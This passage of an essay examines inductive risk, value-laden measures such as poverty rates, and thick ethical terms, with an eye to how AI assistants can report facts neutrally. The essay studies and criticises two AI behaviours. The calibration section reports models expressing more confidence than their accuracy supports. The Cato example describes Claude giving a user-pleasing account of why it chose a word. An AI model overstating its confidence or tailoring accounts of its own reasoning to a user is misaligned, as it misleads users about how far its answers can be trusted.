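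Statisticians make the same decision when they choose a significance level. At the common 5 percent level, a test will indicate an effect in about one of every twenty cases where none exists. Rudner cites a textbook's acknowledgment that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

According to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), the philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

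### Where the threshold lies

Simple algebra shows how much the harm from errors matters in deciding whether to assert a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the harm from asserting it if it is false, and B the harm from failing to assert it if it is true. Assume that getting it right does no harm.

- The expected cost of asserting the claim is (1 − p) × A.
- The expected cost of not asserting it is p × B.

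Asserting is the better choice when (1 − p)A < pB. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + B), so the speaker should assert the claim only when

p > A / (A + B).

Two people can agree about the evidence and still write different lists of facts. Suppose both have read the same studies and put the probability that a higher tax rate drives high earners away at 0.6. One of them worries most about a state losing its tax base without warning. For her a missed truth is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so A = 1, B = 9 and the threshold is 0.1. She states the claim as a fact. The other worries that a false alarm would lead to cuts in school funding. For him A = 9, B = 1 and the threshold is 0.9, so he leaves the claim out.

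Only the relative badness of the two errors matters. At a probability of 0.6, anyone who considers a false assertion more than one and a half times as bad as a missed truth will stay silent. At 0.99, they would have to consider it more than 99 times as bad. This is why inductive risk doesn't justify hedging about the shape of the Earth. Douglas similarly argues that the chance of a meteorite hitting you is so small that it isn't worth working out what would happen if one did.

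The formula can also set the threshold too low. With a threshold of 0.1, the worried taxpayer would assert a claim with a probability of 0.2, even though she believes it is probably false. A threshold that low suits a smoke alarm but not somebody stating facts. One fix is to count dishonesty as part of A, which pushes the threshold above one half. Another is to distinguish accepting a claim as true from acting on it, as the philosopher Isaac Levi did in the early 1960s. For example, a state can prepare for the rich to leave by setting money aside, without asserting that they will. Either fix removes the strangest cases, but the threshold could still be anywhere from one half to near certainty, and most disputed findings in economics have probabilities in that range.

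### Judgments inside the data

Rudner looked at a scientist's decision to accept or reject a finished hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take similar risks of error throughout a study, and she shows where this happens in research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant.

In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists have since re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers. At the middle dose, the original team found tumours in 20 of 50 rats, a 1980 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency found them in 27, and a 1990 review that the paper industry had requested found them in 9. The seven pathologists on the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted and treated four votes as a consensus.

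A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may harm public health. Calling them all cancers may impose needless costs on industry. The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologist which slides came from dosed animals. That could not fully work here, because dioxin had visibly damaged the livers at the two higher doses, and most of the borderline growths were on those slides.

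The choice of method carries the same kind of risk. A stricter significance level produces fewer false alarms about dioxin but more missed dangers. A bigger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Interpreting the results also carries this risk. Fifty rats per dose are too few to reveal a one percent rise in cancer, so the lack of a clear increase at the lowest dose could mean either that the dose was safe or that the sample was too small. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

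In Douglas's account, values can raise or lower the amount of evidence a scientist demands, but wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

Her examples are a problem for fact-value separation because "27 of 50 rats had liver tumours" looks like a plain count but depends on a pathologist's judgment about doubtful growths. An assistant that repeats the number also repeats that judgment, and the user cannot tell this from the sentence. If the assistant knows about all three reviews, it can give all three counts, but for most published figures nobody has repeated the analysis.

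In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject the whole argument. They think it shows only that scientists can be wrong, which everybody already accepts. They point out that scientists use a significance test to decide whether the data show a real difference, but that deciding whether a theory is true takes corroboration by several methods. They also argue that bringing in social values would make scientific disagreements harder to settle, because people agree even less about values than about evidence.

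This is a good defence of science as a long-run enterprise, and an assistant can use it when a field has settled a question. It can report that smoking causes cancer without weighing any consequences itself. But a user who asks about a tax on next month's ballot cannot wait for economists to agree, so the assistant has to respond before they do.

### Reporting the probability

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) responds to Rudner's argument that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concludes that, if it does, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should work out how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

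His main reason is that a scientist cannot know how serious a mistake would be. Suppose that tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor with a child to protect. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, one of them gets the wrong answer. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone would still be wrong for the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can compare it with their own threshold.

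This answer is attractive for an assistant because it could tell both readers of the tax studies that the probability is about 60 percent, and the taxpayers with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 could draw their own conclusions.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that saying the probability is 0.6 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.6, and that this decision needs enough evidence like any other. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he concedes that the objection is among the weightiest against his view, and perhaps fatal. He also admits that his account does not much resemble scientific practice, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to each.

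Rudner's objection is correct, but it is less damaging in practice than it sounds. If the true figure were 0.55 instead of 0.6, neither taxpayer would change their mind. A small error in a probability matters only to people whose threshold is close to it, whereas a flat "yes" or "no" gives nobody a probability to compare with their threshold. The objection is stronger when nobody has good grounds for any number, as with many questions about economic policy. Then "60 percent" is mostly a guess, but its precision makes it look like a measurement.

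Jeffrey mentions another way to avoid the problem, which is for the scientist to decide separately for each use. Someone writing a journal article can hardly do that for every reader. An assistant could, because it talks to one user at a time and can ask what the answer is for. It would then tell the vet that the vaccine is safe and tell the doctor that it isn't safe enough. On a political question, though, the same practice would give supporters and opponents of a tax different facts, which a neutral assistant is supposed to avoid.

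### Hedging until no reasonable doubt remains

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, agrees with Jeffrey that scientists need not accept risky hypotheses, but he does not think they need probabilities either. They can weaken a claim until the evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt. If they cannot say how many cancers dioxin causes, for example, they can give a range, show how the result changes with the model, or say that a certain number is consistent with everything known so far. Betz counts a claim as beyond reasonable doubt if it is as certain as the facts people already rely on without question, such as that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia.

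Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its guidance to authors describes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists barely understand a process and should say so. In the highest, they can give a full probability distribution. In between, they may know only whether something will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, or a range. At each level they claim only as much as they know. Betz defends this approach because he thinks elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models withhold verdicts.

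Douglas had replied to this line of thought in a later book, arguing that somebody must still judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until no serious doubt remains, if necessary by admitting that they do not know.

Other critics focus on how scientists communicate hedged claims. John argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele likewise revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. The IPCC, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. An author whose estimate is around 90 percent faces a smaller version of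 Rudner's problem, because they have to choose a phrase, and understating the probability may cause complacency while overstating it may cause needless expense.

Hedged claims also give the reader less information. "It is possible that high earners will leave" is almost certainly true, so it clears the threshold of both taxpayers, but it would be just as true if the probability were 5 percent, so it barely helps someone deciding how to vote. Betz notes the objection that careful advice leads to worse decisions or gets ignored, and he replies that the critics who raise it offer no detailed evidence. He is right that a sentence free of inductive risk is always available, but whether an assistant should use it depends on how much the user loses by not hearing something stronger. Hedging every claim to the same degree would also make strong and weak findings look equally well supported.

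### Can assistants report their own confidence?

Jeffrey's remedy needs a speaker whose probabilities are accurate. A speaker is well calibrated if the things it says with 80 percent confidence turn out to be true about 80 percent of the time. Researchers have tested many language models for this by asking them for an answer and a number showing their confidence in it.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put six sets of questions to 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time on average. This gap can change a decision. A user who considers a false claim four times as bad as a missed truth should rely on an answer only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right, so she would rely on it if its chance of being right were 88 percent but not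 if it were 79 percent.

The average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, and people tend to show the same pattern. In one test, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and present age, then asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years. They compared the stated confidence with official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34 percent, but the true probability was about 10 percent. For a margin of twenty years, it averaged about 81 percent, and the true probability was 92 percent. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. Their stated confidence on this test correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

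*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 somewhat newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place on a particular day. The models still varied widely. They were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that guesses among four options and says "25 percent" every time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was among the newest, so calibration does not simply improve with each release.

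Most assistants express uncertainty in words more often than in percentages, and the words are less reliable. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) measures how confident hedges such as "probably" and "might" sound to people, and finds that most models use them poorly, although careful prompting helps considerably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models tended to sound decisive rather than unsure, and were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user anxious. If that holds generally, users get less help with uncertainty when errors would do them more harm.

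Part of the trouble may lie in how models express confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a signal inside the models that tracks fairly well whether an answer is correct, while the confidence they express depends on a separate, nearly unrelated signal. Adjusting the second signal to match the first made stated confidence four to seven times better calibrated. Training may have widened the gap. Michael and colleagues suggest that a model will learn to sound assured if the people who rate its answers prefer that tone.

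This suggests that a good model can soon follow Jeffrey's advice on questions with known answers. It gives less reason to think a model can do so on a question like whether a tax will drive people away, because researchers cannot check whether "60 percent" was right. An assistant would do better to explain where the doubt on such a question comes from, for example that two studies found large effects and three found small ones. Where the evidence is so strong that no sensible view of the harm of being wrong would change the conclusion, the assistant should state the fact without hedging.

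### Claims with a value in the definition

More evidence reduces inductive risk, but some factual claims contain a value judgment that no amount of evidence would remove. Alexandrova calls these mixed claims in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment.

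One of her examples is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can test this, but first they need to decide what well-being is. Some psychologists measure the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and still others look for signs of flourishing, such as competence and a sense of meaning. A commuter who hates the train but loves her house might score low on emotional balance and high on life satisfaction. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding what makes a life go well. A scientist who uses a standard questionnaire without thinking about it still makes that choice, or adopts the one the research programme's founders made.

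"Unemployment" works similarly, because it is supposed to describe people who are out of work against their will. The official American rate leaves out anyone who wants a job but has not looked for one in the past four weeks. So someone who gave up looking after a year of rejections isn't counted, although many people would call him the clearest case of unemployment.

Poverty is an example of how much a headline figure can depend on the way it is measured. The United States Census Bureau publishes two national poverty rates. The official measure dates from the 1960s, when a government economist, Mollie Orshansky, multiplied the cost of a minimal diet by three because families then spent about a third of their income on food. The government still uses those thresholds, adjusted for inflation, and compares them with a family's cash income before tax. The supplemental measure bases its thresholds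 on what families now spend on basics such as food, clothing and housing, and adjusts them for local housing costs. It adds food aid, housing subsidies and tax credits to cash income, then subtracts taxes, medical bills and work expenses, including childcare.

| Year | Official poverty rate | Supplemental poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 11.5% | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 11.1% | 12.9% |

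In 2021 the government sent most households stimulus payments and expanded the child tax credit. The supplemental poverty measure counts that money and the official measure does not, so when the programmes ended, the supplemental rate rose by more than four percentage points and the official rate hardly moved. "Poverty rose sharply in 2022" and "Poverty was flat in 2022" are both accurate reports of a Census Bureau figure. A supporter of the tax credit would choose the first sentence and an opponent might choose the second.

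Both definitions are defensible. The official measure is simple, has a long history, and shows how many families would have too little cash without tax credits or food aid. The supplemental measure comes closer to what a family can spend. But a larger survey would not settle whether money spent on childcare counts as available to a family, or whether the poverty line should rise with everyone else's living standards, because these are questions about what people need and what others owe them.

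The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that social scientists could avoid such judgments. In Alexandrova's summary, he distinguished appraising something by an ideal one endorses from estimating how far it meets an ideal one merely describes. An assistant can apply this distinction by naming the measure it uses. If it says "By the official measure, 11.1 percent of Americans were poor in 2023," it takes no position on what poverty is. But a user who asked for "the poverty rate" will probably remember the number and forget the measure, so the assistant's choice of measure still matters.

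Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science but require scientists to disclose the value judgment, check whether the result holds when people disagree about that judgment, and consult the people affected. An assistant can follow the first two rules in a couple of sentences. From 2022 to 2023, the official poverty rate fell slightly and the supplemental rate rose slightly, so an assistant should not simply say that poverty rose or fell. It can give both figures and explain that only the supplemental rate counts tax credits. If both rates had fallen, it could have said that poverty fell and left the definitions for a follow-up question.

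## Words that describe and evaluate at once

An assistant can name the measure behind a poverty rate, but there is no published measure of cruelty. Suppose a user asks what happened at a prison where guards withheld food from inmates and laughed about it. If the assistant calls the guards cruel, it describes their behavior and condemns them with the same word.

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it describes and evaluates at once. A thin concept, such as "good" or "wrong", evaluates with little or no description. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if someone puts their own interests ahead of other people's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains. The thick concepts "courageous" and "reckless" attribute the same willingness to take risks, but "courageous" praises it and "reckless" condemns it.

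Thick words make OpenAI's rule against subjective terms harder to obey. They far outnumber thin words, so an assistant can't just avoid a short list, and removing a thick word also removes information. How much it removes depends on how the word's description and evaluation fit together, which philosophers have argued about since the 1950s.

### Foot's "rude" and Williams's "thick"

In 1958 the British philosopher Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue against the gap between "is" and "ought". She claimed that nobody can consistently accept that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. Saying that it causes offence in this way seems only to describe the remark, while calling it rude condemns it, much as calling it "bad" would. If the first statement is purely descriptive and does entail that the remark is rude, then a value judgment follows from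 a description alone and Hume's Law is false.

The usual reply, modelled on one by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, repeats the argument with a word whose values many people reject. If "rude" follows from causing offence, then "lewd" should follow from overt sexual display. But someone can agree that a dance was an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. At most, they have to accept that the dance was lewd in a sense that doesn't condemn it, and the same should hold for "rude". Foot thought people gain nothing by avoiding the word, and compared doing so to agreeing that a bowl contains dried plums but refusing to call them prunes.

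The exchange leaves open whether the condemnation is part of what "rude" means or just something speakers usually convey with it. If Foot was right, an assistant that writes "He offended his hosts by showing them no respect" is no more neutral than one that writes "He was rude".

The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Williams described thick concepts as guided by the world and guiding action. Whether "cruel" applies depends on what someone did, and if it applies, somebody often has a reason to act. He also thought thick concepts belong to particular ways of life. "Chaste" is useful only within a certain sexual morality, and people who reject that morality tend to stop using the word. This is awkward for an assistant with users in almost every country, because a word that some of them take as plain description will strike others as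 preaching. Putnam also used thick concepts to argue against the fact-value dichotomy.

### A description plus an evaluation

Separabilists believe that a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation that we can separate, at least in principle. In the simplest version of this view, "rude" means "causes offence by showing disrespect, and is bad for that reason". Hare held that the descriptive part of a thick word is more firmly attached to it than the evaluative part. Other people would still understand admirers of the free market if they began to use "selfish" as praise, but nobody would understand them if they began to use it for people who give their money away.

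Simon Blackburn, another British separabilist, argues that we need to separate description from evaluation to criticise how people think. He gives the example of men who call adult women "cute" and thereby admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object, a critic has to identify that appearance without admiring it, and ask why anyone should admire it. Opponents can reply that this takes only a rough idea of what "cute" describes, not a complete description of everything the word covers.

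Most attempts to define "cruel" without value words fail. "Causes pain" would also apply to dentists. "Causes pain for pleasure" leaves out the owner who lets a dog starve because feeding it is a nuisance. "Causes pain for no good reason" handles both cases better, but it relies on the value word "good".

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka responded in 2009 with analyses that don't need a complete description. On their account, a courageous act is one that meets three conditions:

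1. It is good.
2. The agent accepts harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods greater than that harm.
3. The property in the second condition makes any act that has it good.

The word "goods" adds a second evaluation to the description. A hijacker who flies a plane into a building accepts certain death, but whether he is courageous depends on whether his cause is worth anything. Two people can therefore agree about everything he did and felt and still disagree about whether to call him courageous.

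According to Elstein and Hurka, to call a distribution "distributively just" is to say that it is good and that some of its properties as a distribution make it good, without saying which ones. This fits arguments about taxes well. Someone who wants everybody to pay the same rate and someone who wants the rich to pay a higher one can both call their system just and still understand each other.

The approach has the advantage of building a large vocabulary from only ordinary descriptions and a few thin concepts that everyone needs anyway. Its weakness is that Elstein and Hurka offer patterns for analysing words rather than a full set of definitions, and readers must rely heavily on their own values to apply those patterns.

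### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell, a South African philosopher, gave the best-known argument against separating the two parts in 1981. He imagined an outsider who observes a close-knit moral community but doesn't share or even imaginatively enter into its values. The argument has two premises:

1. If a thick concept divides into an evaluation and a description that covers exactly the same cases, then the outsider could learn to apply the concept correctly from the description alone.
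2. The outsider could not do this, because predicting how the community will use the word in new cases requires grasping what the community finds good or bad about them.

McDowell concludes that a concept that both describes and evaluates doesn't divide into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. An outsider to the sexual morality behind "lewd" might learn that the community applies the word to striptease and to certain jokes. He would still have to guess whether it applies to a nude statue, a breastfeeding mother or a tight dress at a funeral.

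The argument is persuasive about why definitions of "cruel" keep failing. It is less successful as a proof that description and evaluation are inseparable, because it only rules out a description that matches the concept case by case. Elstein and Hurka accept that there may be no such match. In their analyses, the outsider fails because he doesn't know which properties make a distribution good, but the evaluation and the description are still two parts. There might also be a matching description that nobody knows yet, just as people used the word "water" for centuries before chemists discovered that it is H₂O.

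Philosophers who conclude that thick concepts are indivisible must also explain how a single meaning can both describe and evaluate. One suggestion is that "courage", like "ought", matters to action without further explanation, while "water" matters only to someone who is thirsty or has another use for it. But on some theories of reasons, courage also matters only to people who care about it.

A language model is a poor test of McDowell's argument about outsiders, even though it can apply "lewd" to new cases without having belonged to any community. The model learned the word from people who were expressing disapproval as they wrote, so its training text already contained the evaluation.

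### Väyrynen's alternative

Both camps usually assume that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. Väyrynen (2012), in *Thick Concepts*, argues instead that speakers imply the evaluation by using the word, that they can withdraw the implication, and that we can explain it by how conversation works. If Zoe says she ate some of the cookies, her listeners will assume she left a few, although "some" doesn't mean "not all". Similarly, on Väyrynen's view, a person who calls a concert lewd asserts only that it was sexually explicit in a certain way. Listeners infer disapproval because they know that people who use the word mostly disapprove of such things. The disapproval is not the main point of the remark.

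Some of his evidence comes from people who object to a word. People who see no special merit in sexual restraint avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" Neither the denial nor the question attributes chastity to her, so both should be harmless if the praise were an ordinary part of what "chaste" asserts. In another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Matti Eklund, a carnival-goer complains that this year's event was fun but not lewd, and hopes next year's will be lewd. The complaint makes sense, but it would be strange if "lewd" meant "bad".

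There is also good evidence that evaluation is part of what these words mean. Someone who says that mocking an insecure person for fun is "cruel and not bad in any way" seems to contradict herself, which is easy to explain if badness is part of the meaning of "cruel". Brent Kyle defends this view in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* (2013), where he counts "murder" among the thick terms. He also offers an explanation for the objectors' silence. Asking whether Isolde is chaste assumes that she could be, but a person who believes that nobody is good for being sexually restrained will think that nobody can be chaste in the full sense.

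Whichever explanation is right, turning a loaded sentence into a denial or a question does not make it neutral. An assistant that says "This tax deduction is not a loophole" has sided with the deduction's defenders and reinforced the idea that a deduction that was a loophole would be shameful.

### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about these sentences. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, asked other people. They used a standard test from linguistics, in which a speaker says something and then cancels part of what it conveyed. If the evaluation in "rude" is only a conversational suggestion, cancelling it should sound clumsy but consistent, like saying that Zoe ate some of the cookies and then adding that you don't mean she left any. If the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, cancelling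 it should be a contradiction, like calling something a couch and then adding that you aren't calling it furniture.

Willemsen and Reuter recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training in what "contradict" means. Each participant read one type of sentence, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy", and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes) whether the speaker had contradicted herself. The study covered six negative words (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish and vicious) and six positive ones (compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest and virtuous). Some participants saw the words applied to a person's behaviour and others to their character.

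| What the speaker cancels | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a definition, as with the couch | 7.33 |
| Criticism of behaviour | 7.29 |
| Criticism of character | 7.21 |
| Praise of character | 6.22 |
| Praise of behaviour | 5.98 |
| A suggestion that a phrase usually carries, as with the cookies | 3.04 |
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |

The negative words were statistically indistinguishable from the definitions. Praise was easier to take back than criticism, but still much harder than a conversational suggestion. Scores varied considerably between words. Cancelling the criticism in "cruel" scored 8.05 for behaviour, while cancelling the praise in "honest" scored 5.12, near the middle of the scale. The test is also fairly noisy, since one definitional sentence, about a lake, scored only 6.10.

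Nobody had predicted the gap between praise and blame from a theory of thick concepts. Perhaps people can easily imagine too much honesty, or honesty at the wrong moment, but can hardly imagine a case that calls for cruelty. Willemsen and Reuter find this explanation attractive but note that the gap also appeared for character, where honesty is rarely a fault. They also suggest that because blame damages reputations, listeners are less willing to excuse a speaker once she has said "cruel". If so, the high ratings for negative words would partly reflect annoyance with the speaker. In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) add that people can use positive words in a deflated way, for acts that are desirable but no more than anyone would expect; "It was honest of him to return the extra change" may be an example.

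The results are evidence against the idea that "cruel" only hints at disapproval in the way that "some" hints at "not all". They are weaker evidence against other pragmatic views. Willemsen and Reuter point out that words can carry information that a speaker doesn't assert but that is still hard to cancel, such as the contrast in "tall but agile". In a reply to Willemsen in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Bianca Cepollaro observes that both sides can explain the results. Defenders of the semantic view can say that participants sometimes read a contradictory sentence non-literally. Their opponents can say that people associate these words with disapproval so routinely that they struggle to set it aside.

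The practical result is clearer than the theoretical one. If an assistant calls a policy cruel, it cannot expect readers to accept that it meant no criticism, even if it says so.

Another experiment, by Willemsen and Judith Martens, is more encouraging for neutral assistants. They asked about a speaker who calls Jim's behaviour cruel but adds that she isn't saying he should have behaved differently. Every thick word they tested scored below the midpoint, and lower even than the conversational suggestions. People apparently take "cruel" as a criticism but not as a claim about what someone should do. If this holds up, an assistant that calls a sanction cruel has made a value judgment but hasn't said whether the government should lift it. The word will still bear on that question, since participants in a related study treated thick terms as strong considerations for or against an option.

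### What a neutral paraphrase loses

Philosophers disagree about whether an assistant can always find a neutral substitute for a thick word. Hare's view implies that it can, and that the substitute loses only the evaluation. On Elstein and Hurka's view, an assistant describing a courageous act neutrally has to say what the agent risked and for what goal, then let readers decide whether the goal was worth the risk. If McDowell is right, no neutral phrase covers exactly the same cases as "cruel". Väyrynen's view implies that an assistant could in principle use "cruel" purely descriptively, but would need other words in practice because readers would still hear criticism.

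They disagree much less about a single act. Even if McDowell is right, the assistant can say that the guards withheld food for three days and laughed when inmates begged. This is longer than "The guards were cruel" but more informative. A reader who concludes that the guards were cruel has made that judgment herself.

Separating fact from value becomes difficult when the assistant has to generalise. A 200-word summary of an inquiry into hundreds of incidents at the prison can't describe each one, so the assistant needs a word for what they had in common. The natural candidates, such as "abuse" and "mistreatment", are thick. It could write that staff "caused pain or deprivation", but this would put a beating in the same category as a cancelled visit. A user may also ask directly whether the emperor Caligula was cruel. A list of his executions is relevant, but it doesn't give the answer that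 any historian of Rome would give without hesitating.

### The words in OpenAI's approved answers

OpenAI (2025) allows subjective terms only with a quotation or a source, but three of the approved answers in its Model Spec contain thick or loaded words without either.

The first is about Tiananmen Square, and the approved answer refers to the "protests and massacre" of 1989. A massacre is the killing of many people who can't effectively defend themselves, and the word also condemns the killing. The description clearly fits, because Chinese troops fired on unarmed civilians in Beijing and killed at least several hundred. A paraphrase such as "the army's killing of unarmed protesters and bystanders" would be about as damning. So "massacre" breaks the rule as written but doesn't harm the answer. If anything, the word is less accurate about the place than about the act, since most of the victims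 died in the streets leading to the square.

The second answer, to a request for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, describes "his regime" as responsible for the deaths of millions. "Regime" can mean any system of government, but people mostly use it for governments they consider illegitimate or oppressive, and rarely for one like Denmark's. The loaded word adds no information here, because the same sentence mentions forced collectivization, purges and the gulag. "Government" would have been just as informative, and "dictatorship" more so, since it describes how Stalin ruled. Few people will object to a harsh word for Stalin, but a model trained on this example may also write "regime" for governments whose legitimacy is in dispute.

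The third answer, about jirgas, describes a jirga as valued for "locally trusted, culturally rooted decisions". This is praise, but the sentence doesn't identify who values jirgas. Elders who sit on a jirga may well value it more than women, whom jirgas have traditionally excluded. "Culturally rooted" is a compliment, whereas "customary" or "based on tradition" would describe the same decisions less warmly. The approved answer mentions criticism of some rulings but doesn't name the critics either. OpenAI also tells the model to present less mainstream traditions with respect, which probably explains the warm wording. Such respect is itself a value, and the model cannot fully express it in a sentence that avoids all subjective terms.

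### A "value-add" and a "compelled purchase"

An author at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noticed the same habit in a conversation with Claude about a rule that makes health insurers cover mental health care on equal terms with other care. Claude called the stricter version of the rule a "value-add". The author objected that every regulation creates winners and losers, and that the losers here are people who pay higher premiums for coverage they don't want. Claude had also taken the side of those who benefit when it used the phrase "hollow out" earlier in the conversation.

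Claude conceded the point and rewrote the sentence to say that the rule's main effect was to extend the coverage requirements to small-group plans that federal law exempts. It attributed its mistake to its training texts, such as statutes, agency documents and journalism, in which mandates are called "protections" and their repeal "erosion". It then proposed to describe regulations by who must do what, who pays and who receives, and to either quote and attribute words of praise and blame or cut them.

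These rules are sensible, and the author's complaint was fair. "Value-add" is close to a thin concept, because it conveys that something is better but almost nothing about how. Removing it took no information out of the answer.

Claude's confession is weaker evidence than it looks. A model's account of why it chose a word is a plausible story rather than an observation of its training, and Claude gave this one to a user who had just asked whether it valued some humans less than others. A patient advocate who pressed as hard in the opposite direction might have obtained the opposite confession. The repaired answer is also tilted. Claude wrote that for people who don't want the coverage, the rule is "a compelled purchase at a positive price", which is how opponents of mandates talk. Supporters would say that everyone pays into a pool because nobody knows who will fall ill. It would be more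 neutral to say that the rule raises premiums for everyone on these plans and lowers the cost of treatment for those who use it.

### Describe, attribute or use the word

An assistant, or the company that trains it, first has to notice that a word is thick. A list of banned terms will always be incomplete. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, offer a more systematic method that uses large collections of text. They find that "truly" and "really" often highlight the evaluative side of a word, which helps to distinguish adjectives like "courageous" from descriptive ones like "narrow" and from ones like "sunny" that only have pleasant associations. A developer could use such a method to flag words for review, but would need another way to choose replacements.

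One solution is to replace the word with a description. This is the BBC's main advice to its journalists about "terrorist". In its editorial guidelines, the BBC allows the word but warns that it can get in the way of understanding, and recommends saying what happened and using more specific terms such as "bomber", "gunman" or "militant". When Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, most of them civilians, the BBC called the attackers militants. British ministers and Jewish organisations were outraged. John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, answered that "terrorist" is a loaded word and that the broadcaster's job is to report the facts and let the audience decide whom to condemn.

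Simpson's defence works for "gunman", which describes what the person was doing. It works less well for "militant", because that word covers everyone from a combative trade unionist to a man who shoots families in their homes. A bland word can evaluate by understating, through the mechanism that Willemsen and Reuter used as a baseline. A speaker who says "some of the cookies" suggests that "all" would be false, since she would have used the stronger word if she could. Likewise, a speaker who knows what happened and calls it an "incident" suggests that it was nothing worse. "June Fourth Incident" is a common name for the Tiananmen killings, and OpenAI's approved answer can use it safely only because "massacre" comes first. One answer that OpenAI rejects goes much further, describing Tiananmen Square as a site of celebrations and "a symbol of unity and pride" without mentioning the killings.

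A description that replaces a word like "terrorist" has to be at least as specific as the word itself. "Hamas gunmen killed 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took about 250 hostages" meets this standard, but "a militant attack" does not.

The second repair is attribution. Later in October 2023 the BBC said it no longer called Hamas "militants" by default and would describe it as a group that the British government and others have banned as a terrorist organisation. This is a true descriptive claim that a supporter of Hamas could accept. But it lets governments decide who counts as a terrorist, and their lists rarely include the armed forces of states. An assistant that uses "terrorist" only when attributing the label to a government will therefore apply it to only one side in many wars.

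Wikipedia's style guide advises editors to avoid labels such as "cult", "racist", "terrorist" and "freedom fighter" unless reliable sources widely use them for the subject, and then to attribute them in the text. Critics ask who decides which sources are reliable. Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, says that its editors exclude too many conservative outlets and that the labels therefore lean left, however carefully editors apply the rule.

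The other founder, Jimmy Wales, raised a different objection in November 2025. The article on genocide in Gaza stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. Wales wanted the opening to report instead which governments and organisations accept that description and which reject it. Many editors replied that the weight of scholarly opinion justified the plain statement, and Wikipedia's neutrality policy also rules out presenting facts as opinions. The choice matters even more for an assistant that follows OpenAI's rules, because it must say plainly that genocide is wrong. If it calls a war genocide in its own voice, it is therefore also making a moral judgment about that war.

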